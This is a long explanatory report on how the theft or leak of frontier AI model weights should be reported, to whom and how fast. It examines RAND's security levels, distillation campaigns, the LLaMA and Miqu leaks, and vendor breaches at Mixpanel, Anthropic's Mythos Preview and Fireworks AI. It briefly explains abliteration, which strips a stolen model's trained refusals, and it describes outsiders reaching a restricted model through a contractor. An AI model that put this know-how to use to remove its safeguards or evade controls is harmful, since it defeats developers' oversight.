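# Reporting the theft or leak of frontier AI model weights: what to report, to whom, and how fast

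## Model weights, how they are lost, and who has to tell whom

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large model, and they hold what the model has learned. The company that trained the model (the developer) stores them as a set of files. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model, so developers of the most capable systems, which the industry calls frontier models, often keep their weights secret. When someone steals or leaks the weights, the firms that hold other copies, governments, and anyone the model could now harm may need to know. Contracts and laws have begun to specify who must report a theft or leak, to whom, and how fast, but their requirements differ considerably.

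A developer rarely keeps its weights entirely in-house. Cloud companies run the machines, contractors and outside evaluators get access to internal systems, and some customers run a model on their own premises. Any of these partners can be a route for exfiltration, the security term for copying data out of the systems where it belongs.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

Model weights are stolen by copying them, so nothing goes missing and the developer's service keeps running. The stolen copy works without any connection to the developer's servers. Changing passwords prevents further copying but does not disable the copy already taken.

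*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, compares building a model with running a stolen one. Building an equivalent model from scratch takes data, algorithms and, for a model like GPT-4, thousands of years of work by a single graphics processor. Running a stolen model takes computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

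A thief who copies a model's weights escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Ordinary customers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a gateway on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests, log them and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported the accounts. It could do so because the model ran on a system it oversaw. When people run a model themselves, "those safeguards are gone", Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News. He was talking about models whose developers deliberately publish the weights, but a thief is in the same position. The stolen copy still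 has the refusals that training built into the model, but they are weak protection because anyone who holds the weights can remove them by altering the weights, a procedure known as abliteration.

A thief who takes encrypted weights without the key can't run the model, so the earliest report should include whether the thief also took the key.

### Four hundred seconds

Take a model with 500 billion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte. The files come to 500 gigabytes, which is 4,000 gigabits, and the thief has a link that carries 10 gigabits per second:

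500 × 10⁹ parameters × 8 bits ÷ (10 × 10⁹ bits per second) = 400 seconds

The transfer would take under seven minutes. Storing the weights at two bytes per parameter would double that time, other traffic on the line would lengthen it, and a link a tenth as fast would need a little over an hour. Nobody drafts, sends, reads and acts on a notice in seven minutes, so notice of a theft will usually arrive after the weights have been copied.

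A fast notice can interrupt a theft only if the weights take a long time to copy out, and a developer can slow the copying by limiting outbound bandwidth. At 10 megabits per second, the same 500 gigabytes would take 4.6 days. If an alarm went off after 24 hours, the thief would have about a fifth of the files, which is not enough to run the model. RAND's benchmark for defence against leading state hackers includes limits on output rate, built into the hardware. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies, points out that Anthropic already restricts outbound bandwidth, though in the network and not yet in hardware. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and a severe burden on legitimate work.

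A late notice is still useful. Once the developer knows how the thief got in, it can close that route before the thief comes back for the next model. Others who hold the same weights, such as a second cloud provider or an evaluator, can check whether the same stolen password or software flaw opens their own systems. People who defend banks, hospitals and power grids can prepare for an attacker who has the model without its restrictions, which means patching sooner if the model is good at finding software flaws. Someone can also start looking for the copies. Files on one private server are a smaller problem than a public download link a week later, so the first hours after discovery matter even though the seven minutes have passed.

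### Theft, leak, unauthorised use and distillation

What a notice can achieve depends on what happened, and people often run four different events together.

In a theft, an outsider or an insider copies the weights without permission. In a leak, someone who held them legitimately releases them, either by accident (leaving files on an open server) or deliberately (a tester posting them online). By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Thefts and leaks differ in who is to blame and how they are discovered, since a leak onto a public site is easy to notice and a theft may not be. Both leave a copy outside the developer's control. A developer that chooses to publish its weights has had no incident, and RAND sees no value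 in guarding particular copies after that.

Unauthorised use of a deployed product is a smaller loss. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of outsiders used Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then on limited release, through a contractor's access in April 2026. The essay does not mention copied weights. Containment, meaning the steps that limit the damage, can succeed in such a case because the developer can stop the use by revoking the access. But on the first day an investigator may see only a misused account and be unable to tell whether the intruder went further. One event can also lead to another. In RAND's example, an attacker with an employee's credentials could reset the usage limits on a customer account and then use that account for distillation.

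Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, without copying its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when a rival does it against their terms of use. The fullest official account of such distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI released on 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of requests, since at least late 2024. The requests went through the developers' own APIs, through cloud providers and resellers, and through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which get round regional restrictions and make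 the traffic hard to trace.

The agencies write in the advisory that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they present this as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction. Some of the advisory's dates also seem inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

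A developer can see much of the distillation in its own records. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies describe: accounts that run day and night without the breaks a person would take, new subscriptions that hit maximum usage almost at once, and coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts. Honest customers can behave in much the same way, and Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that detection is hard because each common method of collecting a model's reasoning also has benign uses. The campaigns also spread their requests over many providers, so each developer sees only the part that reaches its own models.

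The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they know. SecureWorld objects that competing laboratories have no established mechanism for this, and that the advisory does not settle who would convene one or what legal protection the participants would get. Some warnings may also come from the government, since ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports White House plans to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts. The advice is not to alert the suspect. A developer may give a suspected account worse answers without saying so, because an operator who learned of the change would find a way round it.

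The terminology adds to the confusion. The agencies map the campaigns onto MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes a stage called exfiltration, although these campaigns take a model's answers rather than its weights. RAND counts distillation among the ways to steal or mimic weights, alongside model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights from the model's responses. A message that reports "exfiltration from our model" could therefore mean that someone has collected many of the model's answers or has obtained the whole model, so the sender has to say which.

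### Which intrusions a developer or partner could detect

A duty to report does little good if nobody notices the theft or leak. RAND identified 38 attack vectors (ways to reach and copy weights) in nine categories, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of them in the real world. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the class of attacker it should hold off. The levels also differ in what a defender could see.

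| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that could reveal an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, untargeted attacks | Access log for sensitive assets |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate effort | Log of every sensitive interaction; tracking of weight copies across the network |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, insiders | Automated anomaly detection; manual monitoring; frequent checks for compromise; honeypots (decoys that attract intruders) |
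| SL4 | OC4: most standard operations of leading state groups | Logs protected in hardware, with alerts on anomalies; trial attempts to exfiltrate the weights |
| SL5 | OC5: most top-priority operations of the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; active search for unknown software flaws |

The common routes to theft tend to leave traces. A phished password produces a login at an unusual time or from an unusual place, and a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server can be found if someone keeps count of the copies. But the traces may be on another organization's machines. In the breach of the American retailer Target, one of RAND's examples, the attackers broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor and used its access to Target's network. Such an intruder can look to the victim like a known supplier with valid credentials, so the supplier is the one with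 a chance of noticing the break-in first.

Other routes leave far less evidence. Zero-days are software flaws unknown to the vendor, so no patch exists and their use is harder to spot. RAND cites an earlier study of its own, which found a median of five years between an exploit developer finding such a flaw and an outside party finding it. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders forged authentication tokens for Microsoft's cloud, and a system that accepts a forged token treats the intruder as an authorised user. An insider with approved access can get in without forging anything. RAND adds that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

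Two people familiar with the matter place OpenAI and Anthropic at the third level of this scale or slightly below it, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of Financial Times reporting. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers in general at about the same level. This placement is rough because it rests on anonymous sources and an outside commentator, but Anthropic itself concedes that it must invest more against advanced state threats. OpenAI replies that it has many layers of protection. If the placement is right, intelligence services are the thieves that the companies are least equipped to detect during a theft. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery will then work tolerably for criminals and careless employees, but for a state operation it may start years late or never.

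### The three lines of notice

A partner can report an incident to the developer, and the developer can report it to governments and to the people affected, including the public.

The first line, between a partner and the developer, is mostly governed by contract. It matters because a cloud provider can notice 500 gigabytes leaving a data centre at night without knowing what the files are, and the developer, who would know, may never see the traffic. On the second line, from developer to government, the European Union and several American states now impose duties by statute. The third line reaches customers, other holders of the weights, and people who may face attacks that the model makes easier. Reporting quickly can do harm on this line, because the thief learns from a public announcement that the developer knows, and everyone else learns that there is a copy to look for.

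Delays on the three reporting lines add up. If a contract gives the partner two days to tell the developer, and a law gives the developer ten days from when it becomes aware, the government may not hear until the twelfth day, even when both meet their deadlines.

Any contract or law on the subject has to settle four questions, which the cloud provider's strange night-time traffic can illustrate. One is the trigger, meaning what makes an event reportable. It might be suspicion that someone got in, proof that weights left, or later harm to someone. If the trigger is harm, the provider could watch the entire theft without having to tell anyone. Contracts usually use the term "security incident", and its meaning depends on how each contract defines it.

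A reporting rule also needs a deadline, in hours or days, and a defined event that starts the count. A night-shift engineer may discover a theft or leak a week before the company's lawyers learn of it.

A first notice sent within hours can identify the model, the time and volume of the traffic, whether the files were encrypted, and whether the route is still open. The cause, the full extent and the repairs have to wait for a follow-up report. A rule that requires all of this at once gives the sender a reason to wait until the investigation is over.

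The last duty is to contain the breach. The provider can cut the connection and preserve the logs. The developer can revoke credentials and, as owner of the weights, is the natural party to ask a website to take a copy down. If the contract requires the provider only to send notice, the connection may stay open while the email goes unread.

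## Three leaks of model weights: NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

Between October 2022 and January 2024, three companies lost control of model weights. An intruder stole NovelAI's weights. People who had permission to hold the weights most likely leaked Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu. All three leaks became known because someone posted the files for download. At the time, neither the United States nor the European Union had an AI law that required companies to report the theft or leak of weights.

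### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service, run by the company Anlatan, that generates stories and images. In October 2022 an intruder broke into Anlatan's systems, and the weights of its image model were soon circulating along with its source code. Anlatan acknowledged the breach within days and then tried to have the copies removed one link at a time.

It did this with takedown notices. American copyright law lets an owner ask a website to remove an infringing file, and a website that acts promptly is generally not liable for what its user uploaded. In one notice to GitHub, where programmers share code, Anlatan complained about repositories that linked to its software and said this was the second time it had found the same user distributing "our model and development code". A user in the Hugging Face discussion *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* quotes other notices about leaked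 checkpoint files (saved copies of the weights). One of these notices points to a Google Drive address.

A takedown notice applies to only one address at one host, and the repeat offender on GitHub shows how little that can achieve. Altered copies are even harder to remove, because a search for files identical to the stolen ones will miss them. Anyone can make such a copy by training the leaked weights a little further or blending them with another model's. Anything V3, another image model, may be an example. In the same Hugging Face discussion, an anonymous user claims that its publisher had confessed to copyright infringement.

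The notices also gave downloaders a way to check whether the files were genuine. To get a host to act, the owner has to assert that the file is its own. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, and the Lumen database archives others.

### LLaMA, March 2023

On 24 February 2023, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations. They had to request access and accept a noncommercial licence. About a week later the weights were on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that a user called "llamanon" posted the smallest and largest models on a Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. Other reports give 3 March.

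The post was a torrent link. Torrents are a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. At two bytes per parameter, the 65-billion-parameter model is 130 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in just under three hours.

4chan's readers therefore learned of the leak as early as anyone. Meta did not say whether its staff had noticed anything sooner. It responded publicly within about a week, in an email to Vice. According to Boughedda's summary, a spokesperson did not deny the leak, said that Meta shares models with researchers to help evaluate and improve them, and acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The company did not say whose copy had leaked or whether it had revoked anyone's access.

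Meta was much blunter with the websites than with the public. GitHub told a user who had posted LLaMA that Meta had complained of "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", according to a message that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared and Vice quoted. The user's repository went offline and Delangue warned people not to upload LLaMA's weights, but neither affected the torrent.

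Vincent (2023), in *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, reported that some people feared the LLaMA leak would lead to harmful uses, while others expected wider access to improve AI safety.

### The senators' letter

Official questions came on 6 June 2023, 96 days after the probable date of the torrent, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Blumenthal chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its ranking member. In the US Senate letter (2023), they warned that the model could be misused for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model.

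Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat beyond reaffirming Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". Neither a written reply to the senators nor any earlier report from Meta to an authority appears to be public.

The senators asked mostly about the decision to release the model. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks, and experts who spoke to VentureBeat read the letter as a threat to open-source AI. The experts' worry makes sense, because a developer that gives weights to outside researchers on request has already accepted considerable risk, and a rule on reporting leaks would not settle whether it should have done so. But a report in March would have given the senators the facts about the leak, and they could have devoted June to the policy.

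### Miqu, January 2024

On or around 28 January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" put a language model named Miqu-1-70B on Hugging Face, and an anonymous post on 4chan drew attention to it the same day. The model performed suspiciously well. The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model published by the French company Mistral, in most of the community's first tests, and that only GPT-4 did better on one of the benchmarks. Users guessed that Mistral had made it. VentureBeat described theories that the company was leaking its own model as a stunt, or that an employee or customer had leaked it without permission.

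About three days after the upload, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked the model. He said it was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked version was watermarked. It was also quantised, which means that each weight is stored in fewer bits, making the files smaller but the model somewhat less accurate.

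A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model. If each customer's copy carries a different mark, the mark can also show whose copy leaked. Mensch did not say whether Mistral's watermark worked that way, or whether the company used it to find the culprit. He did not name the customer or say whether the original, unquantised weights had left its systems. No report by Mistral to an authority has become public.

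Mistral made little effort to contain the leak. Mensch apparently went to the model's Hugging Face page and suggested that the poster "might consider attribution" instead of demanding removal. In the discussion, titled *Might consider attribution*, one user called the affair a big PR win for Mistral. Another was furious that people were celebrating a stolen model, especially an early-access one that might have had serious undiscovered flaws.

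Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was out of date, by the company's own account, and Meta had by then chosen to publish the weights of Llama 2, on which the model was built. A company that lost its newest and most dangerous model could not respond so casually.

### What a partner could have told the developer

The NovelAI leak involved no partner, since the intruder broke into the company's own systems, whereas the customer's employee leaked Miqu. For LLaMA, Futurism's *Loose Lips* describes someone who had early access as the most likely source. That is an inference, and Meta's remark about people circumventing the approval process leaves open the possibility that the leaker got access under false pretences.

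The best time to give notice was before the upload. If the Miqu customer had seen an employee copy the weights to a personal machine, it could have recovered the machine and called Mistral while there was only one stray copy. It is not known whether there was enough time between the copying and the upload to do this. An employee can copy a file and post it the same evening, in which case the employer learns of the leak only once it is public.

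After the upload, a quick call could still have helped in several ways:

- The customer could have told Mistral on the first day that the model was genuine. That would have spared the company some speculation, and for a dangerous model it would have given governments and defenders those days to prepare.
- It could have checked what else the employee was able to reach. The public had a compressed version, and only the customer's logs could show whether the full one had gone too.
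- It could have closed the employee's access. For LLaMA, the same step would have stopped the same person from collecting and posting Meta's next model.

A partner's report might have been the only way to trace the source of the LLaMA leak. If Meta gave every approved researcher identical files, nothing in the torrent would identify which researcher posted it.

It would not have stopped the LLaMA torrent from circulating, however. And the person best placed to report either leak was the person responsible for it. A partner's duty to report is therefore only useful if someone else at the partner can spot a leak, which requires logs and a colleague who reads them. Meta's approval scheme took requests from researchers, and an individual researcher with a download link may have had no security team. Developers could require such monitoring in the licence terms they now attach to weights held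 by customers.

### The record since 2025

As of November 2026, no theft or leak of a frontier model's closed weights in 2025 or 2026 has been publicly confirmed, though there have been near misses. In May 2026 hackers took 450 code repositories from Mistral, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), but the summary mentions source code and training data, not weights. The outsiders who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 had access to the model, but there is no sign that they copied it.

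The closest case is Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers, so the weights at stake were its customers'. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It began telling customers the next day, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, and published a first bulletin on 9 October. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, writes that the company had found no sign at that point that model data had leaked. On 7 November, Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) still reported that the company had no evidence of access to models.

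Two days later, Fireworks revised its description of the October breach. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. This revision came 34 days after the breach was discovered. In the meantime, in a second intrusion on 24 October, someone had used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines.

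The phrase "incomplete models" is unhelpful because it could mean models whose training had not finished, which may well run, or fragments of files, which may not. 林 and 杨 both take it to mean weights, but a customer would want to know which kind, and whether the intruder copied them or only had access. Fireworks notified law enforcement and blamed the October breach on a financially motivated group. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the business behind such attacks, in which criminals steal credentials for AI services and resell the access, leaving the victim with the bill. On that account, the weights may have been incidental to the theft.

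Fireworks moved fast, and its first notice may have been accurate. But "we have found no evidence" means very little three days into an investigation, and a customer with a valuable model on the platform could easily have taken it to mean the model was safe. A better notice would have stated which systems the company had checked and which it had not.

The lack of recorded cases involving frontier models should be read with the same caution. The NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaks are known because the files appeared in public. An intelligence service or competitor that stole weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, and the developer might never notice. A developer that did notice would have commercial reasons not to disclose the theft unless the law required it.

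A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose someone starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a thief took a frontier model's weights over the past two years, and that only one such theft in ten would have become public by now. Hearing of none should change the estimate to:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

The lack of public reports has barely changed the figure. If nine thefts in ten became public, the same lack of reports would lower it to about 2%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rate of disclosure. But a rate near the bottom of that range is easy to believe while the public learns of thefts mainly when the thief posts the files.

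## Breaches that reached AI companies through their vendors or stayed unreported

In four other cases, enough dates are known to show who told whom, and when. In early 2023 a hacker read OpenAI's internal messages. In November 2025 another took data about OpenAI's users from Mixpanel, an analytics company. In April 2026 outsiders used Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected companies. In October 2026 Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other firms, had two intrusions. Only the Fireworks intrusions are known to have involved model weights, which belonged to Fireworks' customers.

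| Breach | Intrusion | Detection | Notice to the developer or customer | Notice to authorities | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messages | Early 2023, day unknown | Unknown | OpenAI's staff, April 2023 | None to law enforcement | Press report, 4 July 2024 |
| Mixpanel | Day unknown | 8 November 2025 | First contact unknown; data on 25 November | Law enforcement, date unknown | OpenAI on 26 November, Mixpanel on 27 November |
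| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Press report, 21 April 2026 |
| Fireworks, through its own credentials | Start unknown | 6 October 2026 | 7 to 9 October | Law enforcement, date unknown | 9 October |
| Fireworks, through a cloud provider | 23 October at the provider, 24 October at Fireworks | 24 October | Notion on 2 November, possibly about the earlier breach | Unknown | 9 November |

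### OpenAI tells its staff but not the FBI

*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star, cites two unnamed people familiar with the incident, who said the hacker got into OpenAI's messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

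OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement, and they made no public statement. The New York Times published its story 431 to 460 days after the staff meeting, depending on the date of the meeting.

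The executives said they saw no need to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was acting alone, with "no known ties" to a foreign government.

Neither reason would work well for stolen weights. A thief could copy a company's best model without taking any customer records. A hacker may have "no known ties" only because nobody has looked very far, and a private individual can sell what he took to a government. It would be more useful to ask what the stolen material lets someone do, regardless of who holds it now.

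The executives have a better defence on that question, because the breach exposed forum posts rather than a model, and the models of the time were less dangerous. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Less than two years later, Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. A reporting threshold that seemed reasonable in 2023 could be far too high today.

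Some employees were worried at the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, wrote to the board after the breach that OpenAI was doing too little to keep its secrets from the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries. He later said that OpenAI had fired him in spring 2024 for leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to it. The public may not learn of an undisclosed breach until an employee mentions it, and Aschenbrenner had alluded to this one on a podcast before the Times reported it.

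### Mixpanel takes 17 days to hand over the data

Mixpanel tracked how people used the website where software developers manage their OpenAI accounts. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* (2025) dates the company's detection of a "smishing" campaign (phishing by text message) to 8 November. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives 9 November as the day Mixpanel became aware of an attacker who had exported a dataset. Both dates may be right, since Mixpanel could have detected the messages one day and the export the next. But under a contract requiring notice within 24 hours, whether a notice sent on 10 November was late would depend on which date the deadline ran from.

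Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but neither company has published the date it did so. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, 17 days after detecting the breach. OpenAI published its notice the next day, and by then it was contacting users. Mixpanel made a public statement on 27 November, 19 days after detection.

The unpublished date of Mixpanel's first notice to OpenAI matters most for judging the vendor's response. Without it, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether Mixpanel would have met the 24-hour and 48-hour limits in OpenAI's vendor clauses. It would be respectable if Mixpanel had called OpenAI on 9 November and then investigated at length, but not if it had stayed silent for sixteen days.

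Even if the vendor had called quickly, OpenAI would still have needed the dataset to work out whose details the attacker had. If a contract sets a deadline only for the first notice, the vendor can take as long as it likes to hand over the evidence. For stolen weights, the equivalent evidence is the partner's access logs. If a cloud provider reports a suspicious transfer within an hour but releases the logs 16 days later, the developer may not know until then which model was taken.

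### Bloomberg finds outsiders using Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to more than 40 companies, which were to use the model to find and fix software flaws. A small group from a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026). Bloomberg reported the breach on 21 April, 14 days later.

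The group had help from one of its members, a contractor for Anthropic, and from an earlier breach at another company. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that hackers had taken information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, an AI training startup, and that the group used it to guess where the new model was located. OpenAI's executives had treated a loss of internal information as a minor matter in 2023, but in this case such a leak helped outsiders find a restricted model.

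If Mercor's notice to Anthropic had listed these practices among the stolen information, Anthropic could have put the next model somewhere less predictable. It is not publicly known whether Mercor did this. A vendor that reports only stolen files and passwords could easily leave out such a detail, which looks harmless unless combined with a contractor's login.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor environment. According to The Next Web (2026), the company said it had no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Nobody has reported that the group took the weights, and Anthropic appears to have published no findings since.

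It is unclear when Anthropic learned of the access, but it may well have first heard about it from a journalist. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Fortune says the group still had access when Bloomberg reported. If Anthropic had already known that outsiders were using a model it considered too dangerous to release, it would probably have cut them off. It might have been watching them first to find out how they got in, but two weeks would be a long time to do that with this model.

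The vendor should have been able to warn Anthropic sooner, but the contractor who knew about the access was part of the group. As with the Miqu leak, a duty to report would have worked only if someone else at the vendor could see what the contractor was doing.

Outsiders have noticed breaches before the responsible company in other cases too. Infobae reports that the security firm Wiz alerted Northflank, a platform for running software, to a breach on 30 October 2026. In July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) disclosed a break-in that OpenAI only later traced to its own agents. Developers therefore need an address where outsiders can report a suspected theft, and someone to read those reports, including at weekends.

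### Fireworks AI and its customers

Fireworks told its customers about the October breach within three days of finding it, but the customers describe a less orderly sequence of events.

Uber kept drivers' details in cloud storage it had set up for Fireworks' work. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* dates the theft of this data to 7 October, the day after Fireworks first identified malicious activity. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. If those dates are right, a warning on the evening of 6 October might have let Uber close the connection before the thief used it.

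Uber had turned on alerts for the storage area, but they did not go off because the intruder used the provider's valid credentials and normal data flows. The intruders at Target had the same advantage, and so would a thief who used a partner's login to reach a developer's weights.

Four days after hearing from Fireworks, Uber determined that the intruder had reached its data. It took another 28 days to produce the notice, dated 10 November, that it filed with California's attorney general, according to Gil in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*. Uber eventually informed 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*, which takes the figure from TechCrunch.

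Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, heard much later. Fireworks ran AI models for it and sorted its users' queries by type. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) gives this sequence:

- On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks reported unauthorised access. At first the developers believed that it affected only synthetic test data.
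- On the morning of 3 November, Notion cut the connection and deleted its files at Fireworks.
- On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have real customer records.
- On 8 November, the companies had a confirmed list of the data.
- On 9 November, Notion began telling its customers.

The records were transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI, from less than 1% of workspaces. Accounts differ on which of the two intrusions exposed them. Fireworks waited 9 days after detection to tell Notion anything if it was the intrusion through the cloud provider, or 27 days if it was the one through Fireworks' own credentials.

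Notion responded well to the first message. It disconnected the next morning even though it had been told that the stolen data was probably fake, and it didn't learn otherwise until three days later. But if Notion kept no copy of the files it deleted, the deletion made it harder for investigators to establish what had been there. A developer whose weights are stored with a partner should copy the logs and record what was stored before deleting anything.

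The intruder obtained an access key that Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, had given Fireworks. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) reports that the key opened a storage area with records of coding sessions, some of which contained other passwords, and that those passwords opened more of Cursor's systems. On 29 October the intruder used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for programmers, on Cursor's marketplace.

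The tampered version stayed up for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users. It tried to give the attacker remote access to their computers, though CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that a key step would have failed on most machines. Cursor disclosed the incident on 30 October, one day after the extension appeared. The break-in at Fireworks led to malicious software going out under Anthropic's name, even though the intruder had apparently never touched Anthropic's own systems.

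The date when Fireworks first warned Cursor about the key is not public. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor detected the unusual activity through its own monitoring and then revoked the key. By then the attackers already had the credential for publishing extensions. The tampered copy appeared 23 days after Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials and 5 days after the intrusion through the cloud provider. A prompt warning from Fireworks, with an instruction to revoke the key, could have stopped the attack at its first step.

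### Whether customers lost weights at Fireworks

The breach affected some customers' weights. ITPro quotes Fireworks' bulletin as listing "incomplete model weights and datasets" for a limited number of customers, which is clearer than the phrase "incomplete models" in the company's revised account. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026) also lists model weights among the compromised data.

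"Incomplete" probably means the models had not finished training. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes them as partially created. Whether the intruder copied the weights is still not public.

Fireworks specialises in running and training open models, whose weights anyone can download, so the affected files were most likely versions of such models that customers had trained further. Losing one could hurt the customer that paid for the training, but it would not give a criminal a frontier developer's secret model. The same sequence of notices would be much more alarming if it had concerned a secret model of that kind.

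Fireworks has since defended the reassuring wording of its first bulletin. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes Fireworks' explanation that, at the time, "only Fireworks stored secrets" were known to have been accessed. That defence is fair if the bulletin is read as a record of the investigation at that point.

### Where the days went

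The delay in these cases did not always come from the vendor. In this table, the vendor's part of the delay runs from when it detected the breach to when its customer had what it needed to act. The customer's part runs from then until it notified the people affected.

| Chain of notice | Vendor's part | Customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel to OpenAI to users | 17 days, until it handed over the dataset | 1 day |
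| Fireworks to Uber to drivers | 3 days, until it told Uber | 32 days |
| Fireworks to Notion to its customers | 15 or 33 days, until the confirmed list | 1 day |

OpenAI and Notion could each act within a day because the vendor had already done the time-consuming work, or had at least let that much time pass. A deadline on OpenAI alone would therefore have changed little for its users. Uber heard early but then had to find out which drivers' licences were in the stolen files, so a deadline on the vendor alone would have changed little for Uber's drivers.

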